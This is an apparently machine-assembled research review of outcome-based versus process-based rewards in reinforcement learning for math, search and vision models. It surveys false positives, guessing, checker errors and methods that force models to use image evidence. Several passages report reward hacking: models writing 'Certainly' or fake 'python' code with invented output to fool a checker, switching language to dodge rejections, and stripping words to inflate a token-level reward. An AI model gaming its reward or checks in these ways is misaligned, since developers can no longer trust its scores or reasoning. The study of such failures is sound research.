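When only the final answer is rewarded, a search agent that guesses the right year gets the same reward as one that finds it, and a written solution can get full reward even if its steps are wrong. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example of what a model can write after training on final answers alone. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model worked out that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

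Gupta and Joshi call a response a false positive if the checker rewards it but it fails the designer's intended standard, and a false negative if the checker rejects it but it meets that standard. If the designer wants sound reasoning, the solution that ends in 12 is a false positive, and comparing its answer with the answer key more carefully won't change that.

### Why multiple choice makes this common

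Few wrong calculations happen to end in 12. But on a question with four options, a wrong argument followed by a random choice ends at the right option a quarter of the time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, express the share of flawed traces among correct answers as

$$P(\tau^- \mid y^+) = \frac{P(y^+, \tau^-)}{P(y^+, \tau^-) + P(y^+, \tau^+)}$$

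where y⁺ is a correct answer, τ⁺ a sound trace and τ⁻ a flawed one. Suppose a model reasons soundly 40% of the time and is then always right. If it guesses among four options the rest of the time, 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%, of all its responses reach the right answer through a flawed trace. Correct answers make up 55% of its responses, so about 27% of them come from flawed traces. If the model had to write the number itself and its flawed traces were right only 2% of the time, their share would be about 3%.

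When Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a vision model on Geometry3K, accuracy rose by 12.0 points with open-ended questions and by 5.6 points with multiple-choice ones. Some of this difference may arise because a model that can guess among options starts with a higher score and has less room to improve. The researchers also cut off traces partway and let the model continue several times from the same point. It often chose different options, so the reasoning up to that point hadn't determined the answer.

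The quality of the answer options also matters, because a model can sometimes rule out the wrong ones without solving the problem. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, found that plausible wrong options reduce guessing enough to make even two-option questions useful for training.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version of the model learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the model learns to reproduce every step. Another version, initially prompted with five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the process.

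For each model, human annotators checked solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly. The last column gives the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed steps among correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

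The first two versions got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained on final answers made more mistakes in its steps. This became the standard evidence that outcome training produces bad reasoning. However, there is no measurement of that version's steps before training, and Uesato and colleagues mention that its early solutions contained many errors, so training may have reduced them. The bottom row is a better guide to what an outcome reward changes, because that model started as the one in the top row. Its share of flawed solutions rose by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

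The annotators also disagreed a lot. The shares in the first two rows are 4.8% and 7.9% if a flaw counts only when both annotators reported it, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one report is enough. The training method discarded failures instead of penalizing them. In the string-rewriting experiments of Abdulsalam and colleagues, discarding failures produced many more invalid steps than GRPO did.

The same study complicates the contrast between the two kinds of feedback, because a reward model (a model that scores solutions) learned to judge individual steps even though it was trained only on whether the final answer was right. Its step scores agreed with human judgments 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognizing a wrong step is easier than working out the answer. When they trained the five-example version to seek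 high scores from such a reward model instead of matching the answer key, flawed steps among correct answers fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on feedback about each step of a solution with reward models trained on feedback about only the final answer. OpenAI's human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used no reinforcement learning. For each test problem, a reward model chose one of many sampled solutions, and the researchers checked only its final answer. The reward model trained on steps chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics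 exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. A large reward model replaced the human labellers. In one condition it labelled each step, in another it labelled each solution as a whole, and in a third the labels came from checking the final answer. Whole-solution labels from the large model worked noticeably better than final-answer checks, and step labels worked best. The gap between the first two is mostly due to false positives, since the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Step labels improved the results further because they show where the mistake is.

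Lightman and colleagues think the MATH dataset exaggerates the harm from false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The harm could be even greater for yes-or-no questions about a scan, where flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer half the time by luck.

Uesato and colleagues counted reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached correct answers. Lightman and colleagues counted how often a reward model chose a correct answer, so a solution that got there through flawed reasoning still earned full credit. Neither study tested whether a model used an external input, because the problems were self-contained text with no images to interpret or documents to find.

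### Do flawed solutions disappear with training?

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how common flawed solutions are in modern training. They had three open models solve mathematics problems and used the model Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning behind the correct answers. It found flaws in 20% to 40% of these solutions. The share was high on problems a model rarely solved and much lower on problems it usually solved, which suggests that the share should fall as a model improves. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose while the share stayed at around 30%.

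If training raises accuracy while the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stays constant, the model produces more sound solutions and more flawed solutions with correct answers, because the reward strengthens both. For example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 50% and that share stays at 30%, sound solutions rise from 14% to 35% of all responses, and flawed solutions with correct answers rise from 6% to 15%.

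Ding and colleagues' remedy uses GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. A correct answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning (a "flawed solution") earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. Early in training, a group of five might contain three wrong answers, one flawed solution and one sound solution. The average reward is −0.4, so the flawed solution is above average and becomes more likely. Later, with one wrong answer, one flawed solution and three sound ones, the average is 0.4 and the flawed solution becomes less likely. Flawed solutions can therefore help the model progress early on, before training discourages them. This method reduced the share of flawed solutions and raised scores on two mathematics competitions and a science test. The scores are the better evidence because they don't depend on what the checking model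 classifies as a flaw.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that ordinary outcome rewards already improve reasoning. Earlier researchers had noticed that a base model often solves as many problems as the trained one if both get enough attempts, and some concluded that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues argue that the base model gets many of its extra correct answers by luck.

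The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires that attempt's reasoning to be sound. If D of G sampled responses have both a sound trace and a correct answer, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose four of ten responses have the right answer, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. For three attempts, Pass@K is 83% and CoT-Pass@K is 30%.

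Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on final answers, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps.

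They also offer a theorem, which has the same structure as the two-route calculation. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, α the probability that a sound trace ends in the right answer, β the same probability for a flawed trace, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

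Suppose 30% of traces are sound (p = 0.3), and that sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and flawed ones 20% of the time (β = 0.2). If rewards for the final answer are normalized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a sound trace gets about +1.00 on average and a flawed one −0.43. But a flawed trace that reaches the right answer gets +1.20, the same as a sound trace that does. The average for flawed traces is negative only because most of them end in wrong answers.

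The argument therefore depends on α being larger than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, in which a bias from earlier training happens to produce right answers and the reward strengthens it. The assumption is fairly safe in competition mathematics. It is less helpful when a model has to read an image, because some attempts to read it produce misreadings that look much like correct readings. If attempts to read the image lead to the right answer less often overall than the prior does, training makes reading rarer, as in the two-route calculation.

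The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the constant 30% that Ding and colleagues reported. If α and β stay at 0.9 and 0.2 while p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the flawed share of correct answers should fall from 34% to 13%. For it to stay at 34%, β would have to rise to about 0.7, so flawed traces would have to reach the right answer much more often. A model learning shortcuts would show this pattern.

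The two studies may disagree partly because they used different models and different judges. Wen and colleagues' judge counted incomplete reasoning as wrong, so some of the improvement they measured may come from models writing out more of their reasoning. Both studies found that flaws persist. After 180 training steps, Wen and colleagues' model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still had flawed reasoning.

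Besides measuring how much a model's answers depended on its reasoning trace, Yu and colleagues tested whether a second model could reach the same answer from the trace, with and without seeing the question. Outcome training lowered the score on this second test for 17 of 40 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy climbed by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well or better. An outcome reward seems to improve the written reasoning when the model can't get the answer without it, which is usually true of competition problems.

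### Random errors and errors a model can learn

If the reward is meant to encourage sound use of evidence, a final-answer checker makes many errors. The harm from these errors depends on whether the model can learn to cause them.

Suppose first that the checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong responses and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, entirely at random. In the two-route calculation, the difference between the routes' success rates, a − b, becomes

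$$(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)(a-b)$$

When both error rates are 20%, the difference shrinks to 60% of its original size but keeps its sign, so training moves in the same direction more slowly.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors in a checker with systematic ones, which depend on what the model writes. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals. With an accurate checker, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built errors into the checker and measured true performance with an accurate one.

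| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Moderate random errors | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

When the checker systematically rejected some right answers, it did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the rejections. One model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected every right answer written in English.

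Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more harm. The model that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic properly, but once nearly every response was rewarded, it had nothing more to learn. The model rewarded for "python" began writing imitation code and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depends mostly on how often the rewarded behavior occurs before training and whether it usually goes with right or wrong answers. The checker's initial error rate predicted the result poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused fewer errors at first but produced worse models.

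Guesses from the prior resemble systematic errors because they give the same answer to the same kind of question every time. Random guesses are equally likely to be right on every question, so the luck averages out. If most livers in the training set are healthy, the checker keeps accepting "normal", and the model can learn to give that answer more often. Guesses from the prior are also common before training begins. The comparison is imperfect because the keyword earned a reward every time, while a guess from the prior earns one only when it is right. It is also limited because Egashira and colleagues planted simple errors in arithmetic tasks and did not test images or documents.

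Search agents provide a real example. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that the 2018 Wikipedia collection used to train Search-R1 and many similar agents lacks a great many documents. Of 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on a missing document. An agent that answered only from what it retrieved should fail these questions every time and learn nothing from them. But the agent trained on final answers got 1,697 of them right at least once. It got 831 right on every attempt and the other 866 right on only some attempts. For those 866, roughly 10% of the training questions, training probably rewarded lucky recall, although some of the answers may have been in other passages.

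Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did. Rewarded guesses may explain only part of this gain. The outcome-reward agent scored 46.1% with the complete collection when the researchers trained it on only the 5,679 unaffected questions, and 49.5% when they trained it on all 9,000 with the documents restored. The agent had apparently lost more from having fewer usable questions than from learning to guess.

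### Credit for each search

Zhao, Ding and colleagues also tested whether rewarding individual searches helps, by comparing a plain outcome reward with three methods that assign credit to steps. GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in similar situations. IGPO rewards a search by how much it raises the model's probability of giving the right answer. Tree-GRPO creates branches from a shared beginning and compares their outcomes.

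The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions. The researchers used two formats for search requests, a general one called Hermes and the one from Search-R1.

| Model and format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
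| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, Search-R1 | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

The plain reward ranked first in three of the five settings and last in one. Changing the format sometimes mattered more than changing the reward.

To see what the step-level methods had taught, the researchers ran the Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 new questions. At each search, they also had the untrained model write a query from the same position. GiGPO's queries found 49.6% of the documents needed, compared with the untrained model's 40.0%, but the GiGPO agent searched least, only 1.7 times per question. IGPO's agent searched 3.0 times, and 40% of what it retrieved repeated earlier results. The outcome-trained agent wrote slightly worse queries than the untrained model, finding 37.2% of the needed documents instead of 41.7%, but it rarely retrieved the same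 thing twice.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues call this over-correction. GiGPO gives more credit to steps near the end, which encourages short searches, while IGPO gives a reward at every step, which encourages long ones. None of the three methods checks whether the agent understood a document. The comparison therefore shows that these formulas for dividing up credit offer no dependable advantage, but it doesn't test feedback from a judge who reads the steps.

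### Steps that follow from a misread image

A judge who reads the steps can still miss a mistake in the information they rely on. If a model misreads a radius as 3 instead of 2, every later line of its calculation can follow correctly from the wrong value. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution that refers to a "cylindrical hole" in a solid that has no hole. VisualPRM, a reward model trained to score the steps of image problems, gave this step a good score.

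Their method checks the starting points separately. The model that solves the problem must list the visual fact behind each step, such as "the radius is 2". A second model, which doesn't see the solution, extracts its own list of facts from the image and the question. The program then scores how well the second list supports each of the M claims in the first and combines these scores p into one measure of reliability:

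$$r = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}(p_j+\epsilon)\right)^{1/M}$$

The constant ε is tiny and stops a single zero score from making the whole product zero. The formula is a geometric mean, so one unsupported claim lowers the result sharply. Scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05 give about 0.35, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63. When r is low, the method shrinks the scores of all image-dependent steps towards zero.

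The new reward model scored 67.5 out of 100 on a benchmark of human-labelled steps, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM. Six general-purpose models also judged steps better with the method, by 0.7 to 6.9 points. Shrinking a score doesn't change whether it is positive or negative, so those gains probably come from the extracted facts, which the judges could read. Wrong facts did more harm than missing ones. Removing the facts lowered the new reward model's score to 62.1, and scrambling them lowered it to 59.8.

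The method was less consistently useful for choosing among eight solutions. With solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 41.7%, compared with 41.4% for VisualPRM. With a 38-billion-parameter model, the averages were 55.2% and 50.7%, respectively. On a version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image, the method scored more than 6 points below VisualPRM for each of the two smaller models.

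Wang, Guan and colleagues used their method only to score finished solutions, not to train the model that writes them. The model supplies its own list of visual claims, and they note that it can leave out a step's dependence on the image. If it were trained on these scores, it might learn to declare fewer claims instead of reading the image more carefully.

### Judges and the text they judge

Errors by the judge can also shape training. Ding and colleagues found that many models flag too much when they look for flawed reasoning, objecting, for example, to an unsimplified fraction. A model trained to satisfy such a judge would learn to present its work neatly as well as to reason correctly. Judges can also accept too much. Egashira and colleagues chose their keyword experiment because earlier work had shown that a single word can fool a language model used as a judge. Scoring every step gives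 a model more chances to find such a weakness than scoring only the answer.

Even a perfect judge of the steps sees only the text, and Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent the computation inside the network that produced the answer. On the tasks where Yu and colleagues found that a model did as well without reasoning, feedback on the steps could improve the explanations without changing how the model reaches its answers. Chen and colleagues reported large gains from process supervision under changed rules, which shows that answers can change too, but the rule was in the prompt, where a judge could compare it with each step. When the evidence is a photograph or a scan, the judge also needs to see the image and read it better than the model being trained.

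## Changing the tasks or the reward so that evidence counts

Developers can avoid needing a judge that reads images well in two ways. They can change the questions so that a model can't earn an ordinary outcome reward without using the evidence in the image, or they can keep the questions and add a reward component that depends on the image. Changing the questions has stronger research support so far, but only for one kind of picture.

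### Plots that a model has to search

The K8 plots show how Ye and colleagues built a training set around this idea, using a program that generates each plot and its twin. The question about K8 is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" It doesn't name K8, so the model must find the lowest point before reading that point's position. Ye and colleagues also wrote two easier versions for testing only, one that names K8 and one that also marks it with an arrow.

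In a third of the pairs, the point in question moves, as K8 does. In another third, a different point fits the description. In the rest, the picture changes but the answer stays the same. Each plot has two questions (the coordinate question and one about only which point fits), so the 720 pairs make 2,880 training items.

Before training, Ye and colleagues checked that the questions needed the plots and that the model could sometimes answer them, since GRPO needs groups with both right and wrong answers. They had the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answer every item 16 times with the plot and 16 times without it. Without the plots, it got 133 of 46,080 answers right, or 0.3%. On 92.9% of the items, it did better with the plot than without it, and its 16 answers with the plot included both right and wrong ones. In the two-route formula, b is close to zero on such questions, so even an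 unreliable reading of the plot earns more reward than answering from the prior.

They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. One run used the real plots, which had 8 or 12 points. Another used the same questions with gray canvases in place of the plots. The test used new plots with 20 points, and the table shows the gray-canvas run's results on real plots.

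| Test on new 20-point plots | Untrained | Gray canvases, 30 steps | Real plots, 30 steps | Real plots, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question describes the point | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| Question names the point | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Question names it, arrow marks it | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Both twins right, point moved | 14 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

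The bottom row is the best evidence that the model uses the plots more, since a model that ignores them can't solve any of the pairs. Accuracy also rose on the two easier questions, which the model wasn't trained on. The image encoder stayed frozen during training, so the model learned to make better use of the same visual information.

Some of the gain came from finding points that the model couldn't find before. The untrained model failed to identify the described point in 35 of the 200 test items, though it still gave the right coordinate for 5 of them. After 30 training steps on real plots, the model gave the right coordinate for 22 of the 35. The model trained on gray canvases still got 5.

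A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed much of the progress. The reward passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on separate plots with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75.

### What the controls rule out

When Ye and colleagues replaced the test plots with gray canvases, the trained model's accuracy fell to zero. It answered 0 every time, and 0 is never a correct coordinate in these plots.

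Across four runs of each kind, training with real plots beat training with gray canvases by 33.5 to 38.0 points, whereas on Geometry3K gray canvases had produced at least half of the ordinary gain. In these runs, a model with a gray canvas got fewer than 5% of its training answers right, so it had almost no correct answers to learn from. The control confirms that the questions need the plots, but it doesn't show what a model learns when the plots are there and it can earn the reward without using them.

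Ye and colleagues tested that directly with a third control. A larger model described each training plot in words, without seeing the question, and they put this caption in the prompt beside the plot. Everything else stayed the same. After 30 steps, models trained with and without captions both got 97–99% of their training answers right. On new plots without captions, accuracy had risen by 32.3 points after training on plots alone and by 12.0 points after training with captions, so the captions removed nearly two thirds of the gain. When the researchers supplied captions at the test too, the caption-trained models still scored lower (61.0% to 65.5%) than those trained on plots alone (73.0% to 76.0%), so the missing captions don't explain the gap.

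The two-route formula explains this well. Captions raised the share of right answers in the first training step from about 32% to 54%, so text alone had become a good source of reward. With b no longer near zero, the push towards reading the plot was weaker, but it didn't disappear, probably because the captions often left out what the model needed. The untrained model could answer 58.0% of the coordinate questions about 8-point plots from captions alone, and 44.5% of those about 12-point plots.

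An outcome reward is therefore not at fault in itself. Training with and without captions used the same starting model, algorithm, reward and plots, but the questions without captions required more of the model. It learned to read the plots much better when nothing else would earn the reward. Even the caption-trained models ended up better than the untrained one, though, so the experiment shows reduced learning rather than a loss of ability.

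### Effects on other tasks

Training the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on the new plots raised its score from 76.8% to 94.8% on the named-point pairs that Ye and colleagues had built earlier as a test. On pairs with a different visual design, in which the plot marks the value to read, its score rose by only 3.3 points, and by 5.3 in a repeat run. The model became much better at reading labelled coordinate plots, but there is little sign that it made more use of pictures in general.

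Training only on these plots also damaged other abilities. Ye and colleagues mixed them with ordinary image questions from ViRL39K and trained one model for 30 steps on each mixture.

| Constructed plots in the mixture | Finds a described point | Named-point pairs | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 47.0% | 76.8% | 50.9% |
| None | 46.0% | 79.7% | 54.8% |
| One third | 74.5% | 90.8% | 51.9% |
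| Two thirds | 74.0% | 92.7% | 52.2% |
| All | 80.0% | 93.0% | 41.9% |

Making plot questions one third of the training mixture achieved more than 80% of the gain in finding points. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same, without most of the 3.9 percentage points that training on ordinary data alone would have added. The model trained only on plots lost accuracy mainly on multiple-choice questions, where it fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. It may have lost the ability to answer in that format, because the plot questions never offer options.

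These plots are easy to make because a program generates them from stored facts and can change any one of those facts. Medical scans aren't generated this way, so a developer would have to find out which questions need the scan and obtain matching scans with different answers. Ye and colleagues leave natural images for later work.

### Rewarding sensitivity to a damaged image

Developers can keep their existing questions and reward the model for changing its predictions when the image is damaged. PAPO (perception-aware policy optimization), a method from 2025, encourages the model's predictions for an original image and a corrupted copy to differ. Gao and colleagues, whose blind tests appeared earlier, propose a related method, DVRP, which uses three versions of each image: the original, one with random patches hidden, and one with added noise that leaves the content recognisable. The model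 should change its predictions when patches are hidden but not when noise is added.

To measure the change, DVRP uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they move apart. If H is the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, DVRP maximizes

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.01\,D(\pi_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mask}}) - 0.01\,D(\pi_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{noise}}) - 0.05\,(H_{\text{mask}} + H_{\text{noise}})$$

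The last term is there because a model could otherwise satisfy the middle two by making vague predictions that spread probability over everything.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.4% with GRPO, 67.2% with PAPO and 69.7% with DVRP across six benchmarks of mainly mathematical problems and four medical benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 58.2%, 60.4% and 62.3%, respectively. Adding only the term for hidden patches to the larger model's GRPO training raised its average to 68.1%, and adding only the term for noise raised it to 67.0%.

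These gains in accuracy don't show that the model relies more on its images. Gao and colleagues use blind tests to criticise GRPO and DAPO but never run those tests on DVRP. For the medical benchmarks, they also trained on questions from the same four collections they tested on. One of these is PMC-VQA, where the image-trained model that Zafar and colleagues studied had become much better at answering with blank or wrong images. Gao and colleagues' other evidence for better grounding comes from 50 cases judged by a language model, Gemini-3-Pro.

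The objective can also reward unwanted behavior. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with 90% probability when it sees the original image. Hiding patches of the image might make the model unsure, or make it confident that the answer is "no".

| "Yes" with patches hidden | Divergence from the original | Entropy | 0.01 × divergence − 0.05 × entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.61 | −0.023 |
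| 1% | 3.82 | 0.06 | +0.035 |

The objective prefers the second model, which is 99% sure of "no" after losing part of the evidence. A model can improve on this objective without reading the original image any better, because the prediction for that image is the same in both rows. The entropy term also penalizes uncertainty about a damaged image, which discourages the model from admitting that evidence is missing. The weights are small, so correct answers may still dominate training, but the objective rewards a difference in predictions whatever causes it.

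*Evidence-RL* reports that when Qwen3.5-9B, a newer vision model, was trained with PAPO, it began to repeat itself, and 58% of its responses reached the limit of 24,000 tokens. It averaged 41.1% over nine benchmarks, compared with 61.2% after training on correctness alone. PAPO can still help, since an existing version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on its base model by 2.6 points in the same paper. But an extra reward can destabilize training, as it also did when Zhao and colleagues combined a consistency reward with planted captions.

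### Answering from the model's own description

*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents Vision-SR1, a method that rewards a model for describing an image well enough to answer the question from the description alone. The model writes a description, then its reasoning, then an answer. The same model then answers again, given only the question and the description. The response earns 1 point if the original answer is right and 1 more if the second answer is right. It also earns a reward for format.

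This changes which mistakes training penalizes. Suppose a model gives five responses to a question about a diagram. One describes the diagram well and answers correctly, one describes it badly but guesses the right answer, one describes it well but makes an arithmetic slip, and two fail completely. Assume the model answers correctly when working from either of the good descriptions, but not from any of the others.

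| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage | Vision-SR1 reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good description, right answer | 1 | +0.6 | 2 | +1.2 |
| Bad description, lucky guess | 1 | +0.6 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Good description, arithmetic slip | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Failure (each of two) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |

These advantages leave out the format reward. As in the paper, they subtract the group's average but don't divide by the standard deviation. Vision-SR1 makes the careful reading with the slip more likely instead of less likely and gives it the same credit as the guess.

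The method doesn't help on questions that the model can answer from the wording alone. If the model's prior gives the right answer, the model can pass the second round with a useless description and earn both points. It could also write the answer into the description and then copy it. The reward tests whether the description is sufficient to produce the answer, so an invented description that leads to the right answer also passes.

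Li and colleagues compared models trained with the full Vision-SR1 method to models trained the same way but without the reward for descriptions. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was slightly higher with the reward: 52.9% versus 51.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 58.8% versus 57.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

They also tried to measure evidence use. Their language shortcut rate is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly even though another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't get the right answer from the first model's description. The paper reports that the reward lowered the average rate from 7.6% to 5.6% at the smaller size and from 7.9% to 6.7% at the larger. But the smaller model's rates on the individual benchmarks don't show a fall. They average about 5.7% without the reward and 5.8% with it. At the larger size, nearly all of the fall comes from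 one benchmark, MathVerse, where the rate dropped from 15.5% to 4.7%. The rate rose on four of the other seven benchmarks.

Even a real fall in the shortcut rate would be ambiguous, because the rate depends on what the model writes down. A model that reads a diagram correctly but describes it briefly counts as taking a shortcut. Training it to write fuller descriptions would lower the rate without changing how it uses the image.

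### Testing one region of the image

Hiding random patches may leave the decisive part of an image visible. *Evidence-RL* instead chooses a region that probably matters. For each question, it takes a box around a relevant object from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled the objects. It hides that region by replacing the model's internal representation of it with the average of its surroundings, and computes the measure s introduced earlier. It then does the same with three other regions of equal size and compares:

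$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{object}} - \mathrm{mean}(s_{\text{others}})}{\mathrm{std}(s_{\text{others}})}\right), \qquad R = \frac{R_{\text{ans}}}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

R_ans is the reward for correctness. Suppose that hiding the other three regions gives s values of 0.05, 0.13 and 0.20. If hiding the object gives 1.39, as in the earlier example, m is close to 1 and a correct answer keeps its full reward. If hiding the object gives 0.10, m is about −0.4 and the same answer gets almost no reward. In the two-route formula, this lowers the reward for a correct guess from the prior, even on questions where the guess is usually right. Because m can't exceed 1, the model can't keep increasing its reward by exaggerating its reaction, as it can under DVRP.

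The comparison is noisy, however. In a test of seven question types, hiding the labelled object mattered more than hiding a random region in 63.6% of cases. Hiding a randomly chosen object instead mattered more in 48.7% of cases, which is about chance. Answers that ignore the image will therefore often pass by luck, and answers that use it will sometimes fail.

The paper compares this reward with a correctness-only reward on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same 15,314 training questions and number of steps. The table shows four of the nine benchmarks. FREAK consists mostly of conflict items, because its pictures contradict common expectations, for example by showing spectacles with one arm.

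| Training | FREAK | VLMsAreBlind (simple shapes) | HallusionBench | MMMU | Average of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 46.4% | 47.2% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Correctness only | 18.7% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 36.0% | 61.2% |
| PAPO | 19.4% | 70.0% | 58.5% | 33.2% | 41.1% |
| *Evidence-RL* | 23.1% | 73.1% | 78.1% | 75.7% | 73.8% |

The 12.6-point advantage over correctness-only training is the largest in any of these papers, but much of it probably has little to do with vision. Correctness alone produced two thirds of the gain on FREAK and nearly all of the gain on VLMsAreBlind. The biggest difference is on MMMU, where correctness-only training lowered the score by 30 points. Models can answer many MMMU questions without the image, so neglect of the image is unlikely to explain the drop. The region test seems to have prevented some other damage as well. On Qwen3-VL-8B,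 which started from a higher level, the whole method improved on the untrained model by only 1.3 points on average.

The researchers also tried applying the region test to every token of the reasoning trace, not just the answer. Rewards rose higher, but the model had learned to raise its average by leaving out ordinary connecting words. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to a mean of 3.6 tokens. This version did better on FREAK, at 30.4%, but slightly worse on average.

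One of the paper's examples shows a drawback of relying more on images. A science question asks for the mass of a cement truck, offering 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces as options, with a blank image. The untrained model picks 20 tons. The trained model answers that it can't determine the mass from the image, which the benchmark marks as wrong. The researchers count this as the intended behavior, but the question needs no image, and anyone who asked it would want the answer. A model should use its background knowledge when the image is irrelevant, and this reward doesn't train it to recognize those cases. On eight tests without images, the method lowered average accuracy by only 0.27 points, so the problem may be limited to questions that come with an image.

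### Letting the change in accuracy decide

*SIVA-RL* (Tang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need labelled objects, which most image collections lack. It replaces random patches of an image with patches from elsewhere in the same image. A frozen copy of the model answers the question with each version of the image, and a program scores the answers. If the score drops a lot after the change, training pushes the model's predictions for the two images apart, up to a limit. If it hardly drops, training keeps them close together. Cases in between get less weight, and cases where the model fails on the original image get none.

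So SIVA-RL infers from the model's own behavior whether an alteration mattered, without determining which region holds the evidence. Tang and colleagues show why a fixed rule would be wrong for many images. Of 906 questions that a model had answered correctly, it got 61.8% wrong after patches were swapped and still got 38.2% right. It still got 32.2% right when the image was completely black.

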